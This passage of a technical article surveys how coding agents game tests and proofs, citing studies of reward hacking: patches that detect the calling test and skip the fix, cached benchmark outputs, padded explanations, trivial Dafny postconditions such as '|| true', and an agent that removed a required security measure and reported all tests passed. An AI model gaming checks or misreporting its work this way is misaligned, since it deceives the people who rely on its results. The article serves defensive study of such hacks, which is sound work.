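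Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with a simple check and the other with a stricter renaming check. The first copy began to exploit the simple check around step 250, and its scores on the two checks eventually differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. A well-chosen property can therefore remove a particular shortcut. The experiment doesn't rule out other shortcuts, because the researchers measured cheating with the same renaming check they used in training.

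An incomplete property can do harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 2026) trained a small model to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. Ten features described each request, and a program could calculate exactly which ones determined the decision. Training with this program as the check raised the model's true score on new policies from 0.731 to 0.871.

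A weaker check tested only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. Citing every feature always passes this check, just as an empty list always passes a test for sorted order. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its score on the weak check reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667. The harm appeared in all ten replication runs, although its size varied and in three runs it could have been due to chance.

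### Keeping the check out of the agent's hands

The first defence is to keep the properties where the agent can't change them and run them from there on the finished code. Hiding them from the agent gives further protection. In the training tasks described in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the agent sees the specification but never the tests that grade the requested behaviour, so it has to decide for itself what to check. Zhang and colleagues found four shortcuts that still passed on their new inputs. When they removed the test inputs and dimensions from the instructions and had the models try again, none of those shortcuts worked.

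Hiding a property also deprives an honest agent of useful feedback. He et al. found that short counterexamples helped models repair their code, so it makes sense to let the agent run some properties but not edit them.

Code may also detect that a test is calling it. One of the patches in Rajan's audit searched the list of active function calls for two particular tests and skipped the fix inside them. Submitted code can't find the test this way if it runs as a separate program that exchanges only plain data with the test. This setup also stops code from returning special objects that count as equal to anything. However, it makes tests slower, and converting the data takes some extra work.

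The next step is to choose a new random seed after the agent submits its code. Inputs should also vary within a single run. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), agents stored the result they computed during the first correctness check and returned it during the timed runs, so the benchmark now checks correctness several times on different random inputs. Because the same code may pass with one seed and fail with another, the test should record its seed and keep every counterexample as a permanent test case.

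Developers can also hold some properties back until the end. Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests of the same kind as the visible ones did little to help detect cheating, but a held-back property can check a different requirement. For example, the agent might see the order property while the same-elements property stays hidden. Developers must still specify in the task description that the function should keep repeated elements, or an honest agent could fail too. A held-back property loses its value with use, because every failure reported to the agent reveals something about it.

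Having a different person or model write the properties costs more, but it guards against honest misreadings of the task as well as cheating. Only part of the test needs to come from an independent source. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a model writes only the input generators, and trusted human-written solutions supply the expected outputs. A bad generator can waste time or produce invalid inputs, but it can't cause a wrong output to be marked correct. This approach requires a trusted solution, which usually doesn't exist for new code.

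### Watching the inputs and the edits

A log of discarded inputs can show that a test has become too narrow, but not reliably. If each list holds ten numbers drawn from 1 to 20, a condition that excludes repeats discards about 93% of the lists, which is hard to overlook. If the numbers are drawn from 1,000 values, the same condition discards only 4.4% of the lists but still completely hides the fault in `my_sort`. Adding `unique=True` may produce no discards at all, because the generator then builds lists without repeats.

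It is therefore better to log what the remaining inputs look like as well. Hypothesis can do this with its `event` function:

```python
event("has repeats" if len(set(xs)) < len(xs) else "no repeats")
```

If the "has repeats" count drops to zero after an agent's change, somebody should find out why. Logging takes almost no compute, but a person has to choose which features to count. Properties with preconditions need the most attention. *Conjectures, Tests and Proofs* (2021), an overview of tools that discover properties automatically, warns that even 1,000 random tests aren't always enough to refute such properties.

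The last defence is to review every change to a property, a generator or a test's settings. Banning such changes would block legitimate work, since a new feature often requires new tests. Review takes a person's time, but the changes are usually much shorter than the code.

Models can help with this review, but they miss a lot. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic records of coding sessions, some containing one or more of 54 kinds of reward hack. Three software engineers reviewed the records and kept 517, of which 249 contained no reward hacks. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it saw several together.

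These figures are F1 scores, not the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and the scores are averaged over the hacked and honest sessions. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on an even mix of the two. A model can score low because it is too reluctant to flag hacks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms when judging single sessions but missed most of the hacks.

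Models were best at detecting test tampering, which is encouraging for this kind of review. They did much worse on hacks that depended on context, such as misuse of leaked information, and they often excused a hack because the user in the session had accepted the work. Deshpande and colleagues tested the models available in January 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Measuring a check with planted faults

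Planting small faults in working code (mutation testing) shows how much a check actually demands. The mutation score is

faults detected / (faults planted − faults that change nothing)

Suppose someone plants these ten faults in a correct sorting function. The faults, and so the scores, are only illustrative:

| Planted fault | Order | Same elements |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | Detected | Missed |
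| Sorts in descending order | Detected | Missed |
| Leaves the first element in place | Detected | Missed |
| Leaves the last element in place | Detected | Missed |
| Makes only one pass of swaps between neighbours | Detected | Missed |
| Sorts by absolute value | Detected | Missed |
| Removes repeats | Missed | Detected |
| Drops the smallest element | Missed | Detected |
| Returns an empty list | Missed | Detected |
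| Replaces every element with the smallest | Missed | Detected |

The order property alone detects six of the ten faults, and adding the same-elements property raises the total to ten. Adding a length check instead raises it only to nine, because the fault that replaces every element with the smallest one leaves the list sorted and the same length.

Mutation testing also exposes a weakened test. If an agent adds `unique=True` to the generator, the test no longer detects the fault that removes repeats, and the score falls from ten to nine. Rerunning the planted faults after every change to a test therefore flags this kind of weakening automatically. Code coverage, the share of the code that a test runs, does not reveal it. *Teralizer* (2025) points out that coverage is the same whether a test tries one input or hundreds along the same path.

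Braquehais and Runciman's *FitSpec* describes a tool that automates the process for properties in Haskell. The tool changes the function's results on particular inputs instead of inserting faults into its code. The example in FitSpec's documentation is a sorting function with five properties: the output must be in order, have the right length, contain every value in the input, contain no other values, and begin with the smallest value.

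Three of the 4,000 altered functions satisfied all five properties. The simplest returned `[0, 1, 1]` for the input `[0, 0, 1]`. After the example's author added a property that checks how often each value occurs, no altered function satisfied every property. The tool reported that this property and the order property were apparently enough by themselves.

The main drawbacks are the computing time, since every fault needs its own test run, and the effort of excluding faults that don't affect the result. For example, changing `<` to `<=` in a sorting function may only swap two equal numbers, which no test of the result can detect. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) also excludes faults that could never break the property under test. With those faults excluded, the order property would score six out of six in the table above. That score assesses the test inputs fairly but doesn't show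 that the property is too weak for the task.

The choice of faults matters too. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which grades tests written by agents, assigns each planted fault to a requirement in the specification. A whole requirement is then less likely to go unchecked than if a program created the faults by changing symbols at random.

An agent may still find a loophole despite a high score. Rajan compared planting errors with telling agents to cheat on scientific tasks, corrupting the correct outputs of 40 tasks in 780 ways and running each corrupted output through the task's own checker. Five checkers accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it accepted a table whose other results were missing. Agents told to cheat had not exploited any of the five. Planted errors tend to reveal loose tolerances and unchecked values, while an attacking agent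 looks for shortcuts, so both are worth trying.

### An audit of training environments

The rest of Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and revised since, tested how easily a model could pass existing tests with a wrong patch on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model saw the issue, the tests and usually the start of the correct fix, and had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the issue. Rajan then compared how each passing patch and the correct fix behaved on 6 to 12 inputs.

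| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is more reliable, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix without being wrong. The bottom row is closest to ordinary work, where the agent has no correct fix to consult. But all three rows describe models that were instructed to cheat, on tasks from only two projects.

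Wrong patches are sometimes rewarded even without such instructions. Rajan examined 873 agent runs from a collection used to train another coding model. The collection included only runs that had passed their tests, but an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the patches wrong, and estimates based on other reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled these cases, but the model trained on the collection may have learned from dozens of wrong solutions.

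Repairing the tests was harder than finding the gaps. A model wrote new tests to block the wrong patches, but 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. In one trial, an AI judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight weak tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. A new check should therefore be accepted only if it passes on code known to be right and fails on code known to be wrong. Rajan applied this rule to a larger set of training data and obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches. When no correct version exists, a few examples worked out by hand can at least catch checks that reject valid answers.

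### Finding faulty tests before the agent starts

A test that contradicts the task is dangerous because an honest agent can't pass it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that faced such a test while working on website logins. The agent removed a security measure the task had told it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

SpecGuard looks for these contradictions before any agent starts work:

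1. A model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.
2. The same model, in a separate role, translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. In a third role, it connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether they contradict each other.

Hiding the tests in the first step keeps their mistakes out of the specification. Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with deliberately altered tests. They compared it with a majority vote of five judgements by a model that could read the code and the tests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the results were:

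| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Contradictions proved in Lean | 51.1% | None |
| Wrongly declared free of contradiction | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarms on unaltered tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Average cost per task | $0.26 | $0.84 |

The judge detected slightly more contradictions and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it seldom passed a faulty task, mainly because it returned "inconclusive" for a third of them. A team could have a person review the inconclusive tasks as well as the flagged ones, which would catch about 92% of the faulty tasks but also delay about 24% of the sound ones. Detection was higher with some other models, reaching 72.8% with Claude Fable 5.

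Results on real mistakes were weaker. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 faulty tests from recent GitHub projects, and SpecGuard detected nine, eight of them with a proof in Lean. It missed one and returned "inconclusive" for the other twelve.

A proof shows that the two translations contradict each other, but the translations may not be faithful to the task and its tests. The researchers manually checked 60 proofs and judged 52 of the translations faithful, two weak and six wrong.

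## Proving the code correct instead of testing it

Fresh inputs make it harder for an agent to cheat a property-based test, but the test still tries only a tiny share of possible inputs. A proof covers every input that the specification allows. Formal proofs have become fashionable only in recent months, mainly because AI agents can now write them, according to *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026).

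### Proving a loop by hand

The function below finds the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures m in xs
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |xs| ==> xs[j] <= m
{
  m := xs[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |xs|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |xs|
    invariant m in xs[..i]
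    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> xs[j] <= m
  {
    if xs[i] > m { m := xs[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|xs|` is the length of the list and `xs[..i]` is its first i elements. The `requires` line is the precondition that the list isn't empty. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions that the result is in the list and that no element is larger than the result. A function could satisfy only the second postcondition by returning some enormous number, or only the first by returning the list's first element.

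The list can have any length, so nobody can check the loop by following every possible run. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that holds every time the program reaches the top of the loop. In this case, the invariant is that m is the largest of the first i elements. The proof has three steps:

1. The invariant holds at the start. At that point i is 1 and m is `xs[0]`, which is the largest of the first one elements because there is no other.
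2. Each pass through the loop preserves it. Suppose m is the largest of the first i elements. If the next element is larger than m, it is larger than all the earlier ones too, and the program stores it in m. If not, m stays the same and is still at least as large as everything so far. Either way, m is now the largest of the first i + 1 elements, and the program adds 1 to i.
3. It gives the right result at the end. The loop stops when i equals the length of the list, so m is then the largest element of the whole list.

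The loop also has to stop, and it does because the number of elements left, `|xs|` − i, falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

Suppose an agent starts with `m := 0` and `i := 0` and relaxes the first invariant to allow i = 0. The function then returns 0 for `[-5, -2]`. If a generator produces lists of ten numbers, each as likely to be negative as not, one list in 1,024 is entirely negative, so a test on 100 lists would miss the fault about 91% of the time. The proof fails at the first step, because m can't be among the first i elements when i is 0.

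The agent can't get the code verified by deleting the failing invariant, because without it Dafny can't prove that the final result is in the list and rejects the postcondition instead. The agent can therefore choose its own invariants, as long as it can't change the `requires` and `ensures` lines.

### Automatic search and written proofs

Dafny turns each step of the argument into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. For the second step, the solver looks for a list, a position i and a value m for which the invariant holds before a pass but not after it. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the step is proved. Verus works similarly for programs written in Rust. With both tools, the author supplies the invariants and sometimes a few hints, and the solver completes the rest of the proof.

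In Lean and Rocq, the author writes out the proof, usually with commands called tactics that each carry out part of it. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the trade-off between the two approaches. Restricting the mathematics makes reasoning easier to automate, while more general mathematics can express more but leaves more work to the author.

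A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that the code is wrong, because the invariant may be too weak or the solver may have run out of time. Proving the opposite statement is much more informative because, as *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* explains, it amounts to a concrete counterexample. For `my_sort`, the list `[3, 3]` would be enough.

The structure of a program also affects how hard it is to prove correct. In *P3*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of finding the largest element of a list in Lean. One splits the list into its first element and the rest, and the proof can follow the same split. The other is shorter and uses a standard function that starts with a given value and goes through the list, keeping the larger number at each step. To prove this version correct, the agent first has to show that, for any starting value, the result is either that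 value or an element of the list, and is at least as large as that value and every element. The specification doesn't mention a starting value, so the agent has to come up with this more general statement itself.

### Why an untrusted agent can write the proof

Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again. Tests lack this protection because a test's expected answer can be wrong in the same way as the code.

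Kleppmann points out that the proof checker is itself a small, verified program, so it is very hard to get it to accept an invalid proof. This applies best to Lean and Rocq, since Dafny and Verus also depend on a large solver.

The person accepting the code can therefore skip the proof and read the specification. For `Largest`, they read three lines and ignore the invariants. In large projects, they can skip much more. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to verify the messaging software Signal. Those lines depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, 0.4% as many.

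The agent must not be able to leave any part of the proof unfinished. Lean's `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny's `assume` takes a statement as true without proving it. Anyone checking an agent's work has to reject these and make sure the specification requires the right things.

### From simple functions to classical algorithms

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, a task they call "vericoding". They used the 10,868 of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications that remained after quality checks. A model usually had five attempts at each task and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The researchers also scanned its answers for known ways of bypassing the verifier.

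Models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary language made no significant difference. The success rate on the easier task of verifying an existing Dafny program rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

The three main figures don't give a fair comparison of the languages, because the tasks differed. Many were also easy, and a handful of the specifications allowed trivial solutions. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, addressed both problems by writing matching specifications in all three languages for 77 classical algorithms, such as balanced trees and route-finding in networks. The success rates were much lower:

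| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Up to 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Up to 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

These figures exclude solutions that passed the verifier but didn't implement the requested algorithm, as judged by a language model. Excluding them lowered Gemini's rate in Dafny from 55.8% to 40.3%. Some of the rejected solutions bypassed the proof, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others used a simpler algorithm than the task required. These still give correct results if they meet the specification, so the higher figure may be more relevant to someone who doesn't mind slower code.

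The models also failed for different reasons in each language. In Dafny they could usually write valid code, and the difficulty was in the logic. In Verus they often couldn't get the syntax right. In Lean they had trouble finding the right proof steps and sometimes used tactics or lemmas that don't exist. Error messages helped the stronger models a great deal, and Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over its 15 rounds of repair.

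### Larger tasks in Lean

Results in Lean improved quickly. Li and colleagues gave newer models the same 77 algorithms, access to Lean's tools, and up to three hours and $30 per task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.0% with no special instructions. Some of the improvement over the 8–12% in the table must come from the larger budget, but the result suggests that the earlier models' scores were well below what agents could soon do.

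Li and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether an agent should plan the program and its proof together. In their method, P3, the agent sketches several versions of both, picks the pair that looks easiest to prove and only then writes the code. They compared this with an agent that had no special instructions and one told to write the program first and prove it afterwards. The table shows the best model's results on each benchmark:

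| Benchmark | Better of the two other methods | Planned together |
|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 short tasks | 72.0% | 77.2% |
| AlgoVeri, 77 classical algorithms | 40.3% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0, 108 tasks from real libraries | 17.6% | 22.2% |

Each method had only one run per task, and the gain in the last row is only five libraries, from 19 to 24. However, planning together did better for all four models on all three benchmarks, which is unlikely to be luck. On one task, deleting an item from a balanced tree, an agent that wrote the program first produced 6,344 lines without finishing the proof. The agent using the new method compared two plans, then finished in 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes.

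Lean4Commit0 comes closest to ordinary software. Li and colleagues took core functions from 108 open-source libraries in Python, Rust, C, C++ and Java and restated them as tasks in Lean. Some specifications connect several functions. For Fabric, a tool for running commands on remote computers, one requirement is that looking up a setting returns the value last stored for it, and another is that a higher-priority value overrides a lower-priority one.

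The success rate on these tasks could be low even if each piece is not much harder than a short Verina task, because the agent has to complete every function and theorem, and a task contains nearly five of each on average. With joint planning, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 74.6% of the short Verina tasks. If it had the same chance on each of five independent pieces, it would complete all five about 23% of the time, close to the 22.2% it achieved on these tasks. The comparison is rough because the pieces aren't really independent, but it shows why an agent that can usually prove one function correct may still rarely prove a whole library correct.

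In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes describes a larger program of this kind, a version of the compression library zlib that a team of ten agents built in Lean and proved correct without human help. Luu's agents got much less out of formal tools on the similar Zstd task.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Before AI agents, the best-known proof of a large program was for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of verified C per person per working day.

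In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs that Claude had written for 123 libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library. Claude set out to prove that no block could make the program crash.

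EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points. The proofs show that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a negligible share of them.

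The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the code that the 239 entry points can reach, which may leave out other parts of a library.
- It applies to single-threaded programs, so it doesn't cover faults that depend on the timing of parallel tasks.
- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a model of Linux, whereas most servers use other chips.
- It doesn't say that the output is right. A compiled version of `my_sort` could pass, since it loses elements without crashing.

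Trying to prove even this limited property led Claude to bugs that had escaped detection for years, and in some cases it had to patch a library before it could finish the proof. Fuzzers were already testing these libraries, so proofs can catch faults that large numbers of generated inputs miss. The results don't show how an agent would have done if it had spent the same effort on better generators or on reading the code.

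Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs total 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof and about 750,000 lines per entry point. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the total at a billion lines of Rocq. The larger figure may include proofs that Claude later discarded or replaced.

A proof's length is a poor measure of how much it establishes. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger claim than that it never crashes. The twenty person-years spent on that one kernel are therefore not directly comparable to the effort of a single project that addressed the weaker property for 123 libraries. Still, few people would have considered proving even that property for so many libraries by hand.

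### Proofs about machine code and proofs about a copy

Anthropic's proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that the chip runs. Compiled code is harder to reason about than source code, but proving it directly means nobody has to trust the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the same method works for programs in many languages, including hand-optimised machine code. Zellic, a security company, has proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program for x86, the family of chips in most PCs and servers. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind. The x86 instructions are harder to model than those of RISC-V but far more widely used.

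Google DeepMind's work on Signal also covers machine code, here for ARM chips, and proves more than the absence of crashes. The proven properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals the current keys still can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secure again after an attacker has obtained its keys). Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these as the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents wrote the proofs on their own.

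*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) uses proofs to check CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote CPython's functions line by line in Lean and proved facts about the copies. A proof about a copy applies to the original only if the two behave alike, so the agent first compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the accepted work covers 16% of CPython.

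This method depends on testing as well as proof. If a Lean copy differs from the original only on very rare inputs, the comparison can miss the difference, and the proof doesn't cover what Python does on those inputs. But writing Lean copies is probably much easier than reasoning about every machine instruction, and it produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of these describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

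### Finding faults by trying to prove there are none

Many of these faults were found before any proof was complete. Andrews and Zhang explain that writing a proof requires stating exactly what a function does in every case, including odd ones that the manual doesn't mention, such as an object that changes a dictionary during a lookup for that object.

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, saw the same effect in its C++ code. In a summary reposted in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), the company says that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to write proofs in Rocq. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a similar case at Anthropic in *The proof is in the spec*. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software kits, and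 a couple of short prompts led to 16 bug-fixing pull requests.

These are companies' accounts of their own successes, without a controlled comparison. In Anthropic's test on 21 known bugs, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 found fewer bugs by informal proof than by ordinary code review when it had only the code. But no verifier checked those informal proofs, so the model could skip the case that contained the bug. A verifier would have rejected the proof until the model dealt with that case. The lack of a verifier might explain the conflicting results, although nobody seems to have tested this directly.

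Tolmach and Klaus are cautious about such results, even though they work for a company that sells verification services. They say a run like Cherny's is very good at finding bugs but doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

### When a proof is worth its cost

Agents have made proofs easier to produce, but people still have to spend time on them. According to Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, one Rocq proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less useful. It showed that any transaction the Monad network accepts can pay at least its fees, but it covered a model of the system rather than the finished code. The cryptography company Succinct later used Claude to verify a protocol called VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the work took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the protocol,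 and that it exposed a real bug.

A property-based test for one function may take minutes to write. The extra work of a proof is easiest to justify when very few inputs trigger a serious fault. If one input in a trillion triggers it, a computer that tries a million random inputs a second needs about 35 days to have a 95% chance of finding it. A fault that rare might never matter for many programs, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may be able to work out which one triggers it. This is a strong reason to prove the correctness of code that reads files and messages from strangers.

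Some techniques fall between testing and proof. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* describes one that uses the program's structure to narrow the search for failing inputs. The company says the computation required grows with the logarithm of a bug's rarity. If so, finding a bug that one input in a million triggers would take twice as much computation as finding one that one input in a thousand triggers. Ordinary random testing would need 1,000 times as many inputs.

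A proof is also more worthwhile when the code is small, many people depend on it and it seldom changes. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor recommends verifying widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines, and only with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version. Code that changes every day is a poor candidate, because each change can break the proof. If the proof is about compiled code, even a new version of the compiler may break it. An agent can repair the proof, but that takes time and money, and someone has to check that the agent hasn't weakened the specification.

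Most of an agent's everyday changes don't meet these conditions, so property-based tests are usually the better choice. They are also a sensible first step towards a proof. The postconditions of a sorting function can serve as properties with little alteration, and Tolmach and Klaus note that a formal model can provide the expected results for fuzzing and regression tests even if nobody completes the proof. Without testing first, an agent could spend hours trying to prove that `my_sort` keeps every element, when a property-based test would find the counterexample `[0, 0]` in seconds.

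## Checking that a proof proves the right thing

A program with a valid proof can still be wrong if the specification is too weak or the proof relies on a false assumption. A proof is vacuous if it succeeds only because it requires nothing of the program. Dafny accepts all the short examples below, most of which are broken versions of `Largest`, the method that should find the largest number in a list.

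### No postcondition

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
{ m := 0; }
```

This method always returns 0. Without an `ensures` line, Dafny checks only that the method stops and does nothing illegal, such as reading past the end of a list.

The omission is obvious here, but it disappears when a project reports only how many programs its verifier accepted. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an existing system in which a model solves a programming problem in Dafny and a compiler turns the result into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and three sets of problems:

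| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues copied their prompt from the original system, and it included no instruction to write postconditions. Its example was a method without one, followed by checks on particular inputs. When Dafny verifies a program, it assumes that such checks will succeed, and it tests them only when the program runs. The table therefore doesn't show how often a model leaves out a postcondition it was told to write.

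Dafny verified 99.1% of the HumanEval programs, but only 77.4% passed a stricter set of tests. At least a fifth of the programs that Dafny accepted were therefore faulty by that standard.

The bottom row also needs careful interpretation, because a missing tie doesn't prove that a specification is empty. The check looks for an `ensures` line that mentions something defined in the specification file, so it rejects a useful postcondition written directly into the method, such as `ensures m in xs`, and accepts a reference to a definition that is always true. It takes less than 10 milliseconds, which makes it a reasonable first filter, but someone still has to read what it flags.

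Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that rejects any component without the tie, and used it to write Rust programs for two other sets of problems. On one set, 124 of the 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Faulty tests or errors in the translation to Rust could explain some of these failures, but a specification can also be too weak even with the tie. Their example defines a correct maximum as any number that is at least 0, so a program can return 0 for `[5, 3, 7]`.

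Even the programs that passed the hidden tests often had poor specifications. On the second set, 1,316 programs passed, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed further checks that examined the precondition and ran the postcondition on correct and incorrect outputs.

### Postconditions that are too weak or too strong

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int) ensures m in xs || true
{ m := 0; }
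```

The symbol `||` means "or", so this postcondition holds for any output at all.

Training can teach a model to write postconditions like this. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications to existing Dafny programs. When the reward depended only on valid syntax and passing verification, the models drifted towards trivial claims. Some ended in `|| true`, and one was `ensures "abc" == "abc"`.

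Yan and colleagues then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If P stands for a precondition and Q for a postcondition, a new specification earns this reward when

P_ref ⇒ P_new  and  P_ref ⇒ (Q_new ⇒ Q_ref)

A specification is at least as strong as the reference if it covers every input the reference covers and guarantees at least as much about the output for those inputs. Dafny can check both conditions. For the largest model, the extra reward lowered the share of outputs that Dafny verified from 92.6% to 85.9%, but raised the share whose specifications were at least as strong as the reference from 37.3% to 55.3%. Claude wrote the references, so a specification can match one and still be incomplete.

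After this training, Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures by the three-billion-parameter model:

| Type of failure | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification weaker than the reference | 60 | 52.2% |
| Specification that Dafny could not verify | 51 | 44.3% |
| Trivial specification, such as `ensures true` | 4 | 3.5% |

Trivial specifications look rare in Yan's results, while most of the accepted programs in Vempaty's experiment had no postcondition. The two results are compatible because Yan's model had already learned to avoid weak specifications, and because the percentages are shares of its failures, not of everything it wrote. It seems that models often write empty specifications when neither the prompt nor the reward discourages them. Once either does, the usual problem is a specification that is true but incomplete, which is harder to notice.

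*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the possible mistakes with a program that searches a sorted list for a number. The program should return the first position where the number occurs, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

| Mistake | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | Requires each element to be larger than the last, which excludes `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` | The proof doesn't cover some valid inputs |
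| Precondition too weak | Allows the unsorted list `[3, 2, 3]` | Correct code may fail to verify |
| Postcondition too strong | Doesn't allow −1 as an answer | Correct code fails to verify |
| Postcondition too weak | Allows any position where the number occurs | Wrong code can pass |

The mistakes in the first and last rows are the dangerous ones for someone accepting code, because the verifier reports success. The other two waste an agent's time and may lead it to change the specification.

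Agarwal and colleagues asked agents to write specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. They extended Verus so that specifications could run as ordinary code, then tested each one on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if its specifications had been tested only on correct examples, which they should accept. Testing only on correct examples therefore misses many specifications that are too weak.

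A model that can write a correct program may still write a wrong specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Codex on 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, and it solved 153 of them in Python. It also judged its own specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 wrong ones.

Newer models probably do better, and a budget of $2.50 per problem may have limited these agents' performance. But the requirements in contest problems are far more precise than those in most requests to a coding agent.

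### Contradictory preconditions

```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int) requires 0 < |xs| < 1 ensures m in xs
{ m := 0; }
```

No list has a length strictly between 0 and 1, so no input meets this precondition. Any claim about every input that meets it is therefore true, whatever the method does.

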